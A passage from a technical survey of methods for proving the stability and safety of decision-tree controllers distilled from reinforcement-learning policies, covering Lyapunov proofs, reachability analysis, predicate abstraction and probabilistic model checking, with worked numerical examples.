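Inside the level set, V − ρ is zero or negative, so −dV/dt cannot be negative there. For Tedrake's cubic system, choosing λ = 2x² makes −dV/dt + λ(V − ρ) equal to 2x² − 2x⁴ + 2x²(x² − ρ) = 2(1 − ρ)x², which is a square for any ρ up to 1. The evaluator then looks for the largest ρ that has a solution.

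If the search for a polynomial Lyapunov function fails, the system may still be stable. Tedrake notes that some stable polynomial systems have no such function, and that some nonnegative polynomials cannot be written as sums of squares.

### A provably stable tree for the balancing task

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for the tree they had extracted from a network on the balancing task, but neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect returns. One obstacle was the reward, which required only that the pole stay up. Another was that both controllers could only push left or right with a fixed force, and a cart that gets a full push at every step cannot come to rest, whatever the reward.

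Bastani and colleagues therefore changed the teacher, the actions and the tree. The new teacher was an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that uses a model of the system instead of trial and error. It approximates the system as linear around a predicted trajectory, calculates the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost, and repeats this on the improved trajectory. They used a horizon of 50 steps and three repetitions. They switched to a single linear controller, computed in advance, when all four variables were within 0.05 of the target.

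VIPER distilled this teacher into a tree with one test and two leaves, each with a linear formula for the force. The formulas have no constant term, so the force is zero at the target, as it must be for the system to rest there. This tree also earned 200 points.

To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues first approximated the loop as linear and solved for a quadratic function V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix. They then used a more accurate, degree-5 polynomial approximation of the equations of motion to search for the largest ρ for which V falls throughout the level set V(s) ≤ ρ. This took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75, enough to cover every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of the target.

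They compared this with checking V on a grid of states, similar to the method in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). V must fall by some margin at each grid point to cover the gaps between points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. After more than ten minutes, the grid check had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

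The guaranteed range is small for this task. An angle of 0.03 radians is 1.7 degrees, while the pole may lean 12 degrees before an episode ends. Episodes start with each variable within 0.05 of zero, and states with every variable within 0.03 make up 13% of the volume of possible starting states. The level set extends beyond them, but Bastani and colleagues do not report how far. The polynomial approximation adds little error this close to the target, where a degree-5 formula for the sine is off by less than 10⁻¹⁴. A larger difference between the proof and the simulation is that the proof assumes a continuously adjusted force, while the simulated controller acts in discrete time steps.

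The stable tree was also distilled from a teacher designed for stability, not from the reinforcement learning network. The experiment shows that a small tree with such a teacher can be provably stable, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a tree distilled from a network trained only to maximise reward.

### From one leaf to the whole tree

The solver analysed the formula in the leaf that contains the target as if it applied everywhere. Bastani and colleagues then intersected that formula's region of attraction with the set of states in the leaf and took the result as the tree's region of attraction. This step has a gap, because a trajectory can start in the intersection and then leave the leaf, after which a different formula controls the system.

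In a simple example, a cart has position p and velocity v, where dp/dt = v and dv/dt is the force. The tree applies the force −p − v if p ≤ 1, and a force of 1 otherwise. Used everywhere, the first formula would bring the cart to rest at zero from any starting state. Its region of attraction is therefore the whole plane, and the intersection of that region with the leaf's own region contains every state with p ≤ 1. One such state is p = 0.9, v = 2. From there the cart crosses p = 1 after about 0.05 seconds, with a velocity of about 1.85, and the other leaf then keeps accelerating it away from zero.

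The proof works if the level set lies inside the leaf. Under the first formula, V = 1.5p² + pv + v² falls at the rate p² + v². On the boundary p = 1, V equals 1.5 + v + v², which has a minimum of 1.25 at v = −0.5. The level sets with ρ < 1.25 therefore lie inside the leaf. A trajectory that starts in one of them can't reach the boundary unless V rises, so the other formula never applies. The start that escaped has V ≈ 7, which is above the 1.25 bound.

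This check is easy for any quadratic V. On a leaf boundary bᵀs = r, the minimum of V is r²/(bᵀP⁻¹b), a formula the lecture slides also give, and ρ must be below the smallest of these minima over all the leaf's boundaries. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) builds the equivalent requirement into its optimisation, so the certified level set always lies inside the analysed region.

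An intersection can also be valid if no trajectory crosses the leaf's boundary outwards. In the cart example, the level set V ≤ 1.5 extends beyond the leaf, but wherever it meets the boundary p = 1, the velocity is between −1 and 0, so no trajectory leaves there. The part of the level set inside the leaf therefore belongs to the region of attraction. With any higher ρ, the set would include boundary states that are moving outwards. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a box, such as a leaf of an ordinary tree. The flow must not point outwards at any face that the level set touches or, in discrete time, the next state must still be in the box.

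Bastani and colleagues don't report where their tree's single test lies or whether the level set V ≤ 3.75 fits inside the leaf. Their result holds if it fits; otherwise they would need a smaller ρ, which might shrink the guaranteed range of 0.03. They do suggest biasing the tree towards splits far from the target, which makes the level set more likely to fit.

Certifying a region that spans several leaves requires a single V that decreases in each leaf under that leaf's formula. A sum-of-squares program can express this with one condition per leaf and extra multipliers for the leaf's boundaries. If V is smooth and decreases under both formulas at a shared boundary, it also decreases when the controller switches rapidly between them. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) instead covers a larger area by combining many linear controllers, each with its own verified region.

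### Bounding the surrogate's error

For a tree with constant leaves, one can usually hope to prove only bounded stability. One way to do this is to treat the surrogate as the teacher plus an error, π̂(s) = π(s) + e(s). If the teacher's closed loop tolerates bounded errors in its control input, and the quantisation error e(s) is bounded in every state the system can reach, then the state stays bounded.

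Li and colleagues give a condition for this in discrete time. Suppose that at each step

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) + w

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of V that the teacher removes and w is the most that the error can add. When V is above w/κ, the teacher removes more than the error adds, so V falls towards w/κ or below.

In the one-dimensional example, x′ = 1.2x + u, the two-leaf tree's push of 0.5 towards the target differs from the teacher's action, −x, by at most 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. The loop becomes x′ = 0.2x + e. Applying this repeatedly gives

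|x_t| ≤ 0.2ᵗ|x₀| + 0.5(1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …)

The first term vanishes and the series adds up to 1.25, so the long-run bound is 0.625. This agrees with w/κ = 0.5/0.8.

The true long-run range is ±0.5, so the bound of 0.625 is 25% too large. The excess comes from allowing for the worst error at every step. The state could stay at 0.625 only if the error there were 0.5, but it is 0.125, so the next state is 0.25. Adding leaves shrinks the bound and the true range by the same factor. With 128 equal leaves, the bound is 0.0098 and the true range is ±0.0078.

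The error is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 only while x stays in [−1, 1], so the proof must also show that x stays there. From any x in this range, the next state is at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 from zero before any outside disturbance. The tree can therefore withstand a disturbance of up to 0.3 without x leaving the range.

The teacher's margin matters as much as the size of the error. A gentler teacher, u = −0.3x, also converges, with x′ = 0.9x. Its two-leaf tree applies ∓0.15, so the error is at most 0.15, less than a third of the previous one. R² is 0.75 in both cases. But this teacher removes only a tenth of |x| per step, so the bound is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which is outside the range where the error bound holds, and the proof fails. The tree also fails in practice, even though it copies its teacher more closely than the previous tree did. From x = 0.8 it takes the state to 0.81, then further out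 at each step until the state leaves the permitted range.

Al-Tamari and Kadour call for bounding the quantisation error to guarantee stability. Such a proof would need the largest error in each leaf and evidence that the teacher's control loop tolerates errors of that size. Bounding the errors is feasible with the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box. A tree with 128 box-shaped leaves would take 128 such calculations. Showing that the loop tolerates the errors requires a stability proof for the neural network controller, and distillation is often meant to avoid the need for one.

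The error bound can vary across states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) handles disturbances whose bound depends on the state, which would suit a tree with finer leaves near the target.

One can also analyse the tree's own control loop without the teacher. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) does this for systems that follow a different affine rule (linear plus a constant) in each region. It uses mixed-integer optimisation to prove first that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target, and then that it stays there.

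The same argument is short for the two-leaf tree. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the next state, 1.2x − 0.5, is still positive and at least 0.3 closer to zero. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the next state is between −0.5 and 0.1. Negative states behave symmetrically. The state therefore enters [−0.5, 0.5] and stays there, which is the exact answer. The direct proof is better for a small tree and a simple model, while the error bound is more useful when the teacher already has a proof.

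### How far the proofs scale

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of neural controllers except enumeration. Several methods now exist. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, represent V itself as a neural network and build it in a loop:

1. Train V to meet the Lyapunov conditions on sampled states.
2. Divide the state space into the regions in which V is linear.
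3. Check that V is positive at the corners of each region, which is sufficient because V is linear there.
4. Bound dV/dt over each region, splitting the region further if the bound is too loose.
5. Add any counterexamples to the training data and repeat until none remain.

On a 64-core processor, this took 11 seconds for a pendulum with a neural controller and two state variables. A two-jointed robot arm with four state variables took 3,194 seconds, although checking the finished V took 143 seconds of computation. The arm's certified region extends π/8 (about 0.39) from the target in every variable, compared with 0.03 for VIPER's tree. An epidemic model with ten variables and no controller took 77 seconds, so the time needed depends on the equations as well as the number of variables. The check leaves out a box of half-width 10⁻⁶ around the target.

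Proving stability remains difficult for larger systems. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying a V of this form is co-NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Sum-of-squares programs also grow quickly with the number of variables. The one that Bastani and colleagues solved involves polynomials of degree 8 in four variables, which in general means a matrix with 70 rows. With the 17 variables of the half-cheetah robot, the matrix would have 5,985 rows, and the robot's contacts with the ground would not be polynomial. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports that the computation its verifier needs also grows rapidly with the number of variables.

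Language models may help find V. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes a certificate for a given policy, and formal tools check it. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof if the checker is sound and the conditions are stated correctly.

Most of these methods are designed for neural controllers, and not all of them work for trees. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the closed loop is continuously differentiable, which excludes a tree whose force jumps at a boundary. The discrete-time conditions of Li and colleagues do not require smoothness. Because the action within each leaf is constant or linear, an evaluator could check these conditions leaf by leaf, leaving out a neighbourhood of the target if the action is constant.

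Recent work on decision trees has focused more on properties other than stability. König and colleagues verify safety over a fixed number of steps, and *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (2025) assesses a tree controller for a reactor by its accuracy and closed-loop performance. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) says it covers safety, robustness and reachability, and does not list stability separately.

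### What the evaluator must know about the system

An exact proof requires the system's equations, not just a simulator. The proof can still handle small uncertainties if a single V falls for every possible value of the unknown quantities. Tedrake calls such a V a common Lyapunov function. Suppose the growth factor in the one-dimensional example is only known to be between 1.1 and 1.3. Under the teacher's control, each step then reduces |x| to at most 0.3 times its previous value, and the bound for the two-leaf tree rises from 0.625 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

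When the equations are unknown, researchers can learn a model of the system, prove stability for that model and account for its error. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), earlier researchers did this with a neural network and used limits on how quickly the functions can change to extend the guarantee to the real system. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) uses a finite sample of data without a model, so its guarantee is probabilistic.

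## Proving safety from every start state

Safety requires only that the system never enters a forbidden state, such as a pole leaning more than 12 degrees. A pole that swings forever within that limit is safe, even though it is not stable. A safety proof has to cover every permitted start state, including the rare ones that test episodes miss. For a decision tree, the two main methods are constraint solving, which searches for a run that fails, and reachability analysis, which follows all possible runs at once. If the system behaves randomly, a model checker can calculate the probability of failure instead.

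### Safety properties and averages

So far, safety has meant that the system stays inside a safe set for a given number of steps from every start state, which is an invariance property. One start state that leads to a failure violates this property, however many others succeed, but barely changes the average return.

A policy can also be safe without being stable. Under the two-leaf tree, the state of the one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u never settles at its target, but it stays between −1 and 1. In the balancing task of Bastani and colleagues, the cart has to keep moving to the right, so stability is not a sensible requirement, but one can still require that the pole never fall.

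Other properties require the system to reach a goal within a given number of steps from every start state. König and colleagues also call this "safe", so a "safe" policy in their experiments with the underpowered car always gets the car out of the valley within 200 steps. A reach-avoid property combines both kinds and requires the system to reach the goal without entering a forbidden state on the way.

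### Searching for a failure with a constraint solver

A constraint solver decides whether a system of equations and inequalities has a solution. To prove safety, the evaluator describes a run that breaks the safety property as equations and inequalities, then runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds for all of the infinitely many start states in the set.

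For one step of the two-leaf tree, the constraints are:

- x₀ is between −1 and 1.
- x₁ = 1.2x₀ − 0.5 if x₀ is positive, and x₁ = 1.2x₀ + 0.5 otherwise.
- x₁ is below −1 or above 1.

They have no solution, because x₁ is never more than 0.7 from zero. Each further step adds another variable and another equation.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues applied this method to their toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around the screen without friction and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree chooses one of three paddle movements in each of its regions. The system is therefore linear within each of a finite number of regions, so solvers such as Z3, which they used, can handle it.

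A game of Pong can last for ever, but a formula can cover only finitely many steps. Bastani and colleagues got round this by proving that the ball always comes back. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and return. If every ball that starts in the top half of the screen is back there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from that point, and the player never loses. (The paper's formula joins the cases for each step with "or" where it needs "and". As printed, it would not constrain the ball's movement at all, so this must be a misprint.)

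The 31-node tree had a perfect score of 250 in testing, but the solver found the counterexample near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues examined it and found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had made a clearly bad choice. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. The solver proved that either change ensures the player never loses, and each check took less than five seconds. The counterexample led to a specific rule that a person could edit, whereas a low score would have shown only that something was wrong.

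Bastani and colleagues' safety proof for the balancing task covers much less. The equations of the cart and pole are nonlinear, and nothing in the task plays the role of the ball's return, so they used a linear approximation and checked only ten steps. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for that long from every permitted start. This excludes little more than the worst policies, because ten steps last 0.2 seconds in the standard simulation, where even a controller that always pushes the same way takes about nine steps to drop the pole.

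Similar trees have failed over longer runs. König and colleagues extracted 21 VIPER trees from another teacher, and the three with the highest returns all passed the ten-step check. But none of the 21 has a safety proof for 200 steps, and 20 of them failed within 200 steps in simulation. The original 2018 tree might do better, but a ten-step proof gives little reason to expect it.

### Following all the states at once

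A single formula for 200 steps is hard to solve because it contains 200 copies of the policy. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this one-shot approach with reachability analysis, which computes the set of states the system can reach after a few steps and uses that set as the start of the next calculation. Each calculation is much smaller, but any error in one set carries over to the next, so the sets can grow larger than they should.

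König and colleagues verify trees in this way. They begin with a box that contains all the start states, and each step has four parts:

1. Cut every box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in a single leaf and has a single action.
2. Apply that action to each piece and compute a new box that contains all the possible next states.
3. Discard duplicates, and any box that lies inside another box with the same action.
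4. Check whether any box extends beyond the safe set. If one does, the verdict is "unsafe". If none does by the last step, the verdict is "safe".

For the two-leaf tree, the start set [−1, 1] splits at zero. The positive half moves to [−0.5, 0.7] and the negative half to [−0.7, 0.5]. Both intervals are inside the safe set, so the first step is safe. The second step starts from these two intervals.

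Ordinary decision trees suit this method because their leaves are boxes, so cutting a box along the leaf boundaries divides it exactly into smaller boxes. A neural network's decision boundaries can have any orientation, so the pieces would not be boxes.

### Boxes, zonotopes and false alarms

The second part of each step can introduce an error, because the exact set of next states is usually not a box. Suppose a cart has a position p and a velocity v, both between −1 and 1. In the first step it moves by v, and in the second it moves back by v, so it returns to its starting position, between −1 and 1. After the first step, the smallest box has p between −2 and 2 and v between −1 and 1. The box does not include the constraint that a cart at position 2 must have velocity 1. In the second step, the verifier therefore subtracts every velocity in the box from every position, which gives a range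 for p from −3 to 3. If the track ended at 2.5, the verifier would report a failure that cannot happen.

A zonotope avoids this error. It is a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of directions, and a point can move a limited distance along each direction. In the example, the zonotope after the first step contains the points p = a + b, v = b, with a and b between −1 and 1. The second step subtracts v from p, which leaves p = a, so p again ranges from −1 to 1. Zonotopes are exact whenever the next state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope.

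The better choice depends on the task. König and colleagues used zonotopes for the underpowered car because its position and velocity are closely linked. They used boxes for the balancing task, where the trees switch actions so often that errors from cutting zonotopes would dominate.

With either shape, a "safe" verdict is a proof. The computed sets contain every state the system can reach, so if they stay inside the safe region, the system does too. König and colleagues also round every bound outwards so that the computer's limited precision cannot invalidate the result. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, as the track example shows.

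False alarms were rare in the car experiments, where 98.6% of the 2,737 start regions without a proof contained a simulated run that missed the goal. In the balancing task, each new box was typically at most 0.02% too wide, but these errors accumulate. A box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf also produces an extra piece with a different action. König and colleagues tested the effect by dividing the start states that led to a reported violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe beyond the step of the original violation, so it was a false alarm. The trees may still fail later, but the reported number of safe steps is often too low.

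### Violations between time steps

The checks so far examine the system only when the controller acts. A drone could be inside its permitted corridor at each of these moments but leave it briefly in between. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for trees that also covers the time between decisions.

The tree still chooses an action at regular intervals and holds it constant until the next decision. Within each interval, the method approximates the motion by a polynomial in time and adds an error range large enough to cover the difference from the true motion. The polynomial and its error range, taken over the whole interval, give a set that contains every state the system passes through. The method then evaluates them at the end of the interval to get the set of possible states at the next decision,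 and splits that set along the tree's thresholds.

Schilling and colleagues tested this method on five trees distilled from neural networks. The largest had 177 nodes and controlled a drone with six state variables. It was fitted by plain imitation to only 500 recorded actions, so its safety was not obvious, but they proved that the drone stays in its corridor and reaches the goal within 30 decisions. The paper gives two different times for this proof, 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes. Earlier researchers had verified the drone's neural network, but they had to divide the start states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each.

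### Proofs without a time limit

A proof for 200 steps does not cover step 201. Researchers can sometimes extend the proof to all future steps by showing that the system has no new states to reach. The two-leaf tree takes every state in [−1, 1] to a state in [−0.7, 0.7]. Since the second interval lies inside the first, a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there at every later step. Researchers call this a fixpoint.

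Schilling and colleagues proved, by finding a fixpoint, that a five-node tree for the balancing task keeps the pole within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright forever. The paper gives the limit in degrees, but the unit must be radians because a single push turns the pole by more than 0.06 degrees. König and colleagues say their own proofs on this task reach about nine times further than earlier work. This is true of the ten-step proofs they compare against, but not of Schilling and colleagues' proof, which has no time limit.

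The two results are hard to compare, however, because the properties differ. In their slides, Schilling and colleagues show the whole tree:

- If the pole's angle is at most −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if its angular velocity is at most −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

These rules ignore the cart's position, and the property concerns only the pole. Both thresholds are negative, so the pole leans slightly to the left on average, and the cart has to keep accelerating to the left to stay under it. By a rough calculation, the cart reaches the end of Gymnasium's track after about eight seconds, or 400 steps, so the tree can balance the pole indefinitely and still fail the standard task. König and colleagues also require the cart to stay on the track, which is harder to prove.

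No algorithm can decide for every tree whether the system ever reaches a forbidden state when the number of steps is unlimited. Schilling and colleagues show that a tree can simulate a general-purpose computer even when the state just moves in the direction the tree selects. The problem is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is undecidable. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the computation probably grows very quickly in the worst case.

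Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, use another method to prove safety for any number of steps. They divide the states into finitely many groups, according to which of a list of conditions each state meets. They draw an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

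Suppose the one-dimensional system has a weaker two-leaf tree that pushes towards zero with a force of 0.15, and every run starts between −0.5 and 0.5. If the states are split into those inside [−1, 1] and those outside, an arrow leads from the first group to the second, because the tree takes 0.99 to about 1.04. This is a false alarm, since no run that starts within 0.5 of zero ever reaches 0.99. The method then adds a condition, such as whether the state is within 0.5 of zero. The tree keeps every state in this smaller group inside it, so no arrow leads out and the proof is complete.

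Each arrow requires reasoning about only one decision of the policy, which Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann identify as the method's advantage over a formula that covers the whole run. They developed the method for neural networks in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. However, the number of groups can double with each new condition.

Jain and colleagues applied the method to tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees and choose the action with the highest total. They distilled the ensembles from neural networks for planning problems, including a factory logistics task based on an Airbus application and a task in which a small robot must not drive into walls. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and typically took orders of magnitude less time to verify. A solver built for tree ensembles was at least ten times faster than general-purpose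 solvers on all but the smallest problems. An ensemble is much harder to read than a single tree, though, so these surrogates are better suited to replacing a network than to explaining it.

### Repairing a tree from counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand. König and colleagues automate the process by retraining the tree in situations that lead to failure. By the time a failure occurs, it is too late to recover, so the method works backwards from it, reversing one recorded action at a time, to find states from which a better policy might still succeed. It goes back 10 steps for the balancing task and all 200 for the car, because the car's failure to reach the goal becomes certain only at the end and the mistake may have come at any point.

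Only half of the training episodes start in these regions, so that the tree can still handle ordinary situations. After each round of training, the verifier checks the new tree. On the balancing task, the new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the old one. On the car task, the verifier must prove it safe from a larger share of the start states than it could for the old tree.

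The baseline uses the same training and the same verifier, but all of its episodes begin in the usual start states:

| | Before repair | Half the starts from counterexamples | Usual starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing: mean number of steps proven safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Balancing: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Balancing: runs stopped by lack of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
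| Car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The counterexamples helped in both tasks, but about three quarters of the measured gain on the balancing task occurred without them too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from further training combined with a verifier that rejects worse trees. The counterexamples' true advantage could be larger than measured, because more of the runs that used them reached the memory limit before the verifier found a violation. Runs with counterexamples also progressed faster. On the car task, 20 of them had a complete proof after one round, compared with 13 baseline runs.

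The repaired balancing trees lost more return than those in the baseline. The median return was 492, so most trees were hardly affected, but a minority became much worse and lowered the mean. None of the repaired trees has been proven safe for all 200 steps.

These trees were trained directly by reinforcement learning, so the repair has no teacher to follow. Using the same procedure on a distilled surrogate would probably move the tree away from the network it is supposed to explain. An alternative is to look up the teacher's actions in the counterexample regions, add them to the training data and refit the tree, as in DAgger. This keeps the surrogate close to its teacher but removes the failure only if the teacher acts safely in those regions.

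### Systems that behave randomly

In many systems, the same action can have different results, and a failure may be possible under any policy. For example, a blood bank cannot guarantee that it will never run out, because demand might be unusually high for several days in a row, so it is more useful to ask how likely a shortage is.

If the states and the policy are fixed, the system is a Markov chain, in which each state has known probabilities of moving to every other state. The probability of failure within k steps then follows from the probabilities for k − 1 steps:

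p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p_{k−1}(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and p is always 1 in a failed state. Suppose stock is normal, low or empty. Normal stock becomes low with a probability of 0.1 each day and otherwise stays normal, while low stock runs out with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise returns to normal. From normal stock, the chance of running out within two days is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and within three days it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038. A probabilistic model checker does this calculation for thousands or millions of states. Its result is exact up to small numerical errors, whereas a simulation gives only an estimate.

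Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied this to a neural network policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and its state records the day of the week, the stock of each age and any pending order. The policy chooses how many units to order on each weekday. Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand. The model checker calculated a 2.9% probability of a stockout within 200 steps (100 days) and a 1.1% probability that the storage becomes full, which could lead to waste.

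The calculation was feasible because the policy visits only a small part of the state space. Starting from the initial state, Gross looked up the policy's action, added all the states that could follow, and repeated this for each new state until no more appeared. The resulting model had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. The procedure does not require the policy to be a neural network, so an evaluator could check a distilled tree the same way.

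For this model, Gross could also calculate the optimal policy's stockout probability. It is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 90 million times lower than the network's 2.9%. Simulation could have estimated the network's figure well enough, since 1,000 episodes give a standard error of about half a percentage point, but confirming the optimal policy's figure would take around ten billion episodes. The comparison also shows that the network is far from optimal at avoiding stockouts, which its average reward alone does not reveal.

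A model checker can also check more detailed properties. Gross calculated a 1.5% probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units. About half of all stockouts would therefore happen without a warning period in which staff could reorder.

As with the balancing tree, the result depends on how the property is defined. The model counts a stockout only when the total stock is zero after the day's delivery arrives. If demand exceeds the stock on a Wednesday and an order arrives for Thursday, some patients go without platelets, but the model records no stockout. The probability also depends on the horizon and roughly doubles between 200 and 400 steps, so a figure of 2.9% means little without the horizon.

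Model checking can also detect when closer imitation makes a policy less safe. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of small policy networks directly. In one run, it edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement. The model checker detected this, and after one more round of edits the network met the requirement again.

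This kind of model checking needs a finite number of states, so a continuous system such as the pole would first have to be divided into cells. The grouping method is one way to reduce the number of states, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends it to random systems.

### What limits these proofs

Memory is the immediate obstacle to reachability analysis. A tree with L leaves can split each set into as many as L pieces at every step, so k steps can produce up to Lᵏ sets. The actual number is usually far smaller, because most sets lie within a single leaf. Schilling and colleagues found that the difficulty depends mainly on how often sets straddle a boundary, and less on the size of the tree. The balancing task is therefore difficult to analyze even with small trees, because a good controller keeps the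 pole close to the threshold where the push changes direction, and the sets straddle that threshold repeatedly.

Dividing the start states into smaller parts makes the sets more accurate, but requires more computation as the number of variables grows. The car always starts at rest and only its position varies, so König and colleagues could divide the range into 16,384 parts. In the balancing task, all four variables vary at the start, and dividing each range into only 100 parts would give 100 million boxes. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a controller that swings the pole up from a hanging position, although that task has the same four variables as the balancing task.

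Frequent control updates let a controller respond sooner, which engineers usually prefer, but they also make verification harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that earlier methods could prove safety for a smaller region when a neural controller updated more often, because errors accumulated over more steps. The same should apply to trees. An evaluator should therefore convert the number of proven steps into seconds. The 92.7 steps in the balancing task cover less than two seconds of operation.

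Like the stability proofs, all these methods require a model of the system. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the full Atari version of Pong, so they could not check whether their 769-node tree ever loses. Instead, they calculated how far each state variable can change before the tree selects a different action. For five randomly chosen states, this distance was between 0.5 and 2.8 units, and each calculation took less than three seconds. A similar check of a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and did not finish within an hour for the fifth. This test can show that small sensor errors will not change a decision, but it cannot show that the decision is right.

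If only recorded data are available, one can again learn a model and allow for its errors. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) trains a neural network to predict how the state changes and uses separate data to estimate the range of its prediction errors. Its reachability analysis assumes the worst error in this range at every moment. The guarantee therefore depends on the estimated range, which may be too narrow in situations that the data do not cover. If the policy is found to be unsafe, the method calculates backwards from the forbidden states to find the start states that can lead to them. The remaining start states are safe under the same assumptions, so an operator could still use the policy if every run begins in one of them.

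## What a proof about the surrogate says about the teacher

A proof that a surrogate is safe or stable covers only the surrogate. If the network it imitates stays in control, that network can still fail, because distillation makes the two policies similar but rarely identical. Engineers can deal with this gap by deploying the surrogate instead, converting the network into a tree that acts identically, bounding the difference in behaviour between them, or keeping the network and blocking its unsafe actions.

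### Why results do not carry over

For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that the repaired toy Pong tree never loses, but their proof does not cover the network the tree imitates. The network did not share the tree's original flaw, but the researchers had "no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist" for it.

A counterexample is still useful because it is a specific start state, and the evaluator can test the teacher from it in one episode. If the teacher also fails, the evaluator has found a real flaw, but if it succeeds, the evaluator has learned only about that start state.

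A surrogate can also be safe when its teacher is unsafe. Suppose the one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u has to stay between −1 and 1, and the teacher follows u = −x except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it applies u = 0. From 0.90 the next state is 1.08, so the teacher fails from every start in this interval, which is 0.5% of the range. A two-leaf tree fitted to this teacher averages the teacher's actions within each leaf, so it doesn't reproduce the flaw. It pushes with about 0.50 on one side and 0.49 on the other, which keeps every start between −1 and 1 safe forever. The proof that the tree is safe is correct, but the teacher is still unsafe, and 50 random test episodes of the teacher would miss the flaw 78% of the time.

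A small tree has too few branches to represent narrow exceptions in the teacher's behaviour, so it can easily omit the kind of flaw that a safety proof is meant to find.

### Deploying the surrogate

The simplest solution is to put the surrogate in control, so that the verified policy is the one that acts. For toy Pong this is better than using the network, because only the repaired tree has a proof.

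On harder tasks the surrogate may perform worse or become very large, as the half-cheetah tree did. Larger trees also take longer to verify. When Bastani and colleagues tested how far the state can change before an Atari Pong tree selects a different action, each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds for DAGGER's tree, more than ten times as long as for VIPER's smaller one. It is therefore worth looking for a smaller tree before starting a proof.

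The proof also applies only to the exact controller that engineers checked. If they later edit a rule, refit the tree or filter its output, they have to verify the controller again, as Bastani and colleagues did after each repair.

### Converting the network into an identical tree

A proof about the tree also holds for the network if both take the same action in every state. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build such a tree from the network's weights, without recorded episodes. Engineers can then verify the tree and keep running the network.

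The method works for networks made of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the whole network reduces to linear formulas in the state. The last layer has one output per action, and the network takes the action with the highest output. The algorithm starts with all states at the root of the tree and applies three rules at each node:

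1. If a hidden unit is positive for some of the states that reach the node and zero for others, split the node on the sign of that unit's sum.
2. If no such unit remains, but two actions can each have the highest output, split the node on which of the two outputs is larger.
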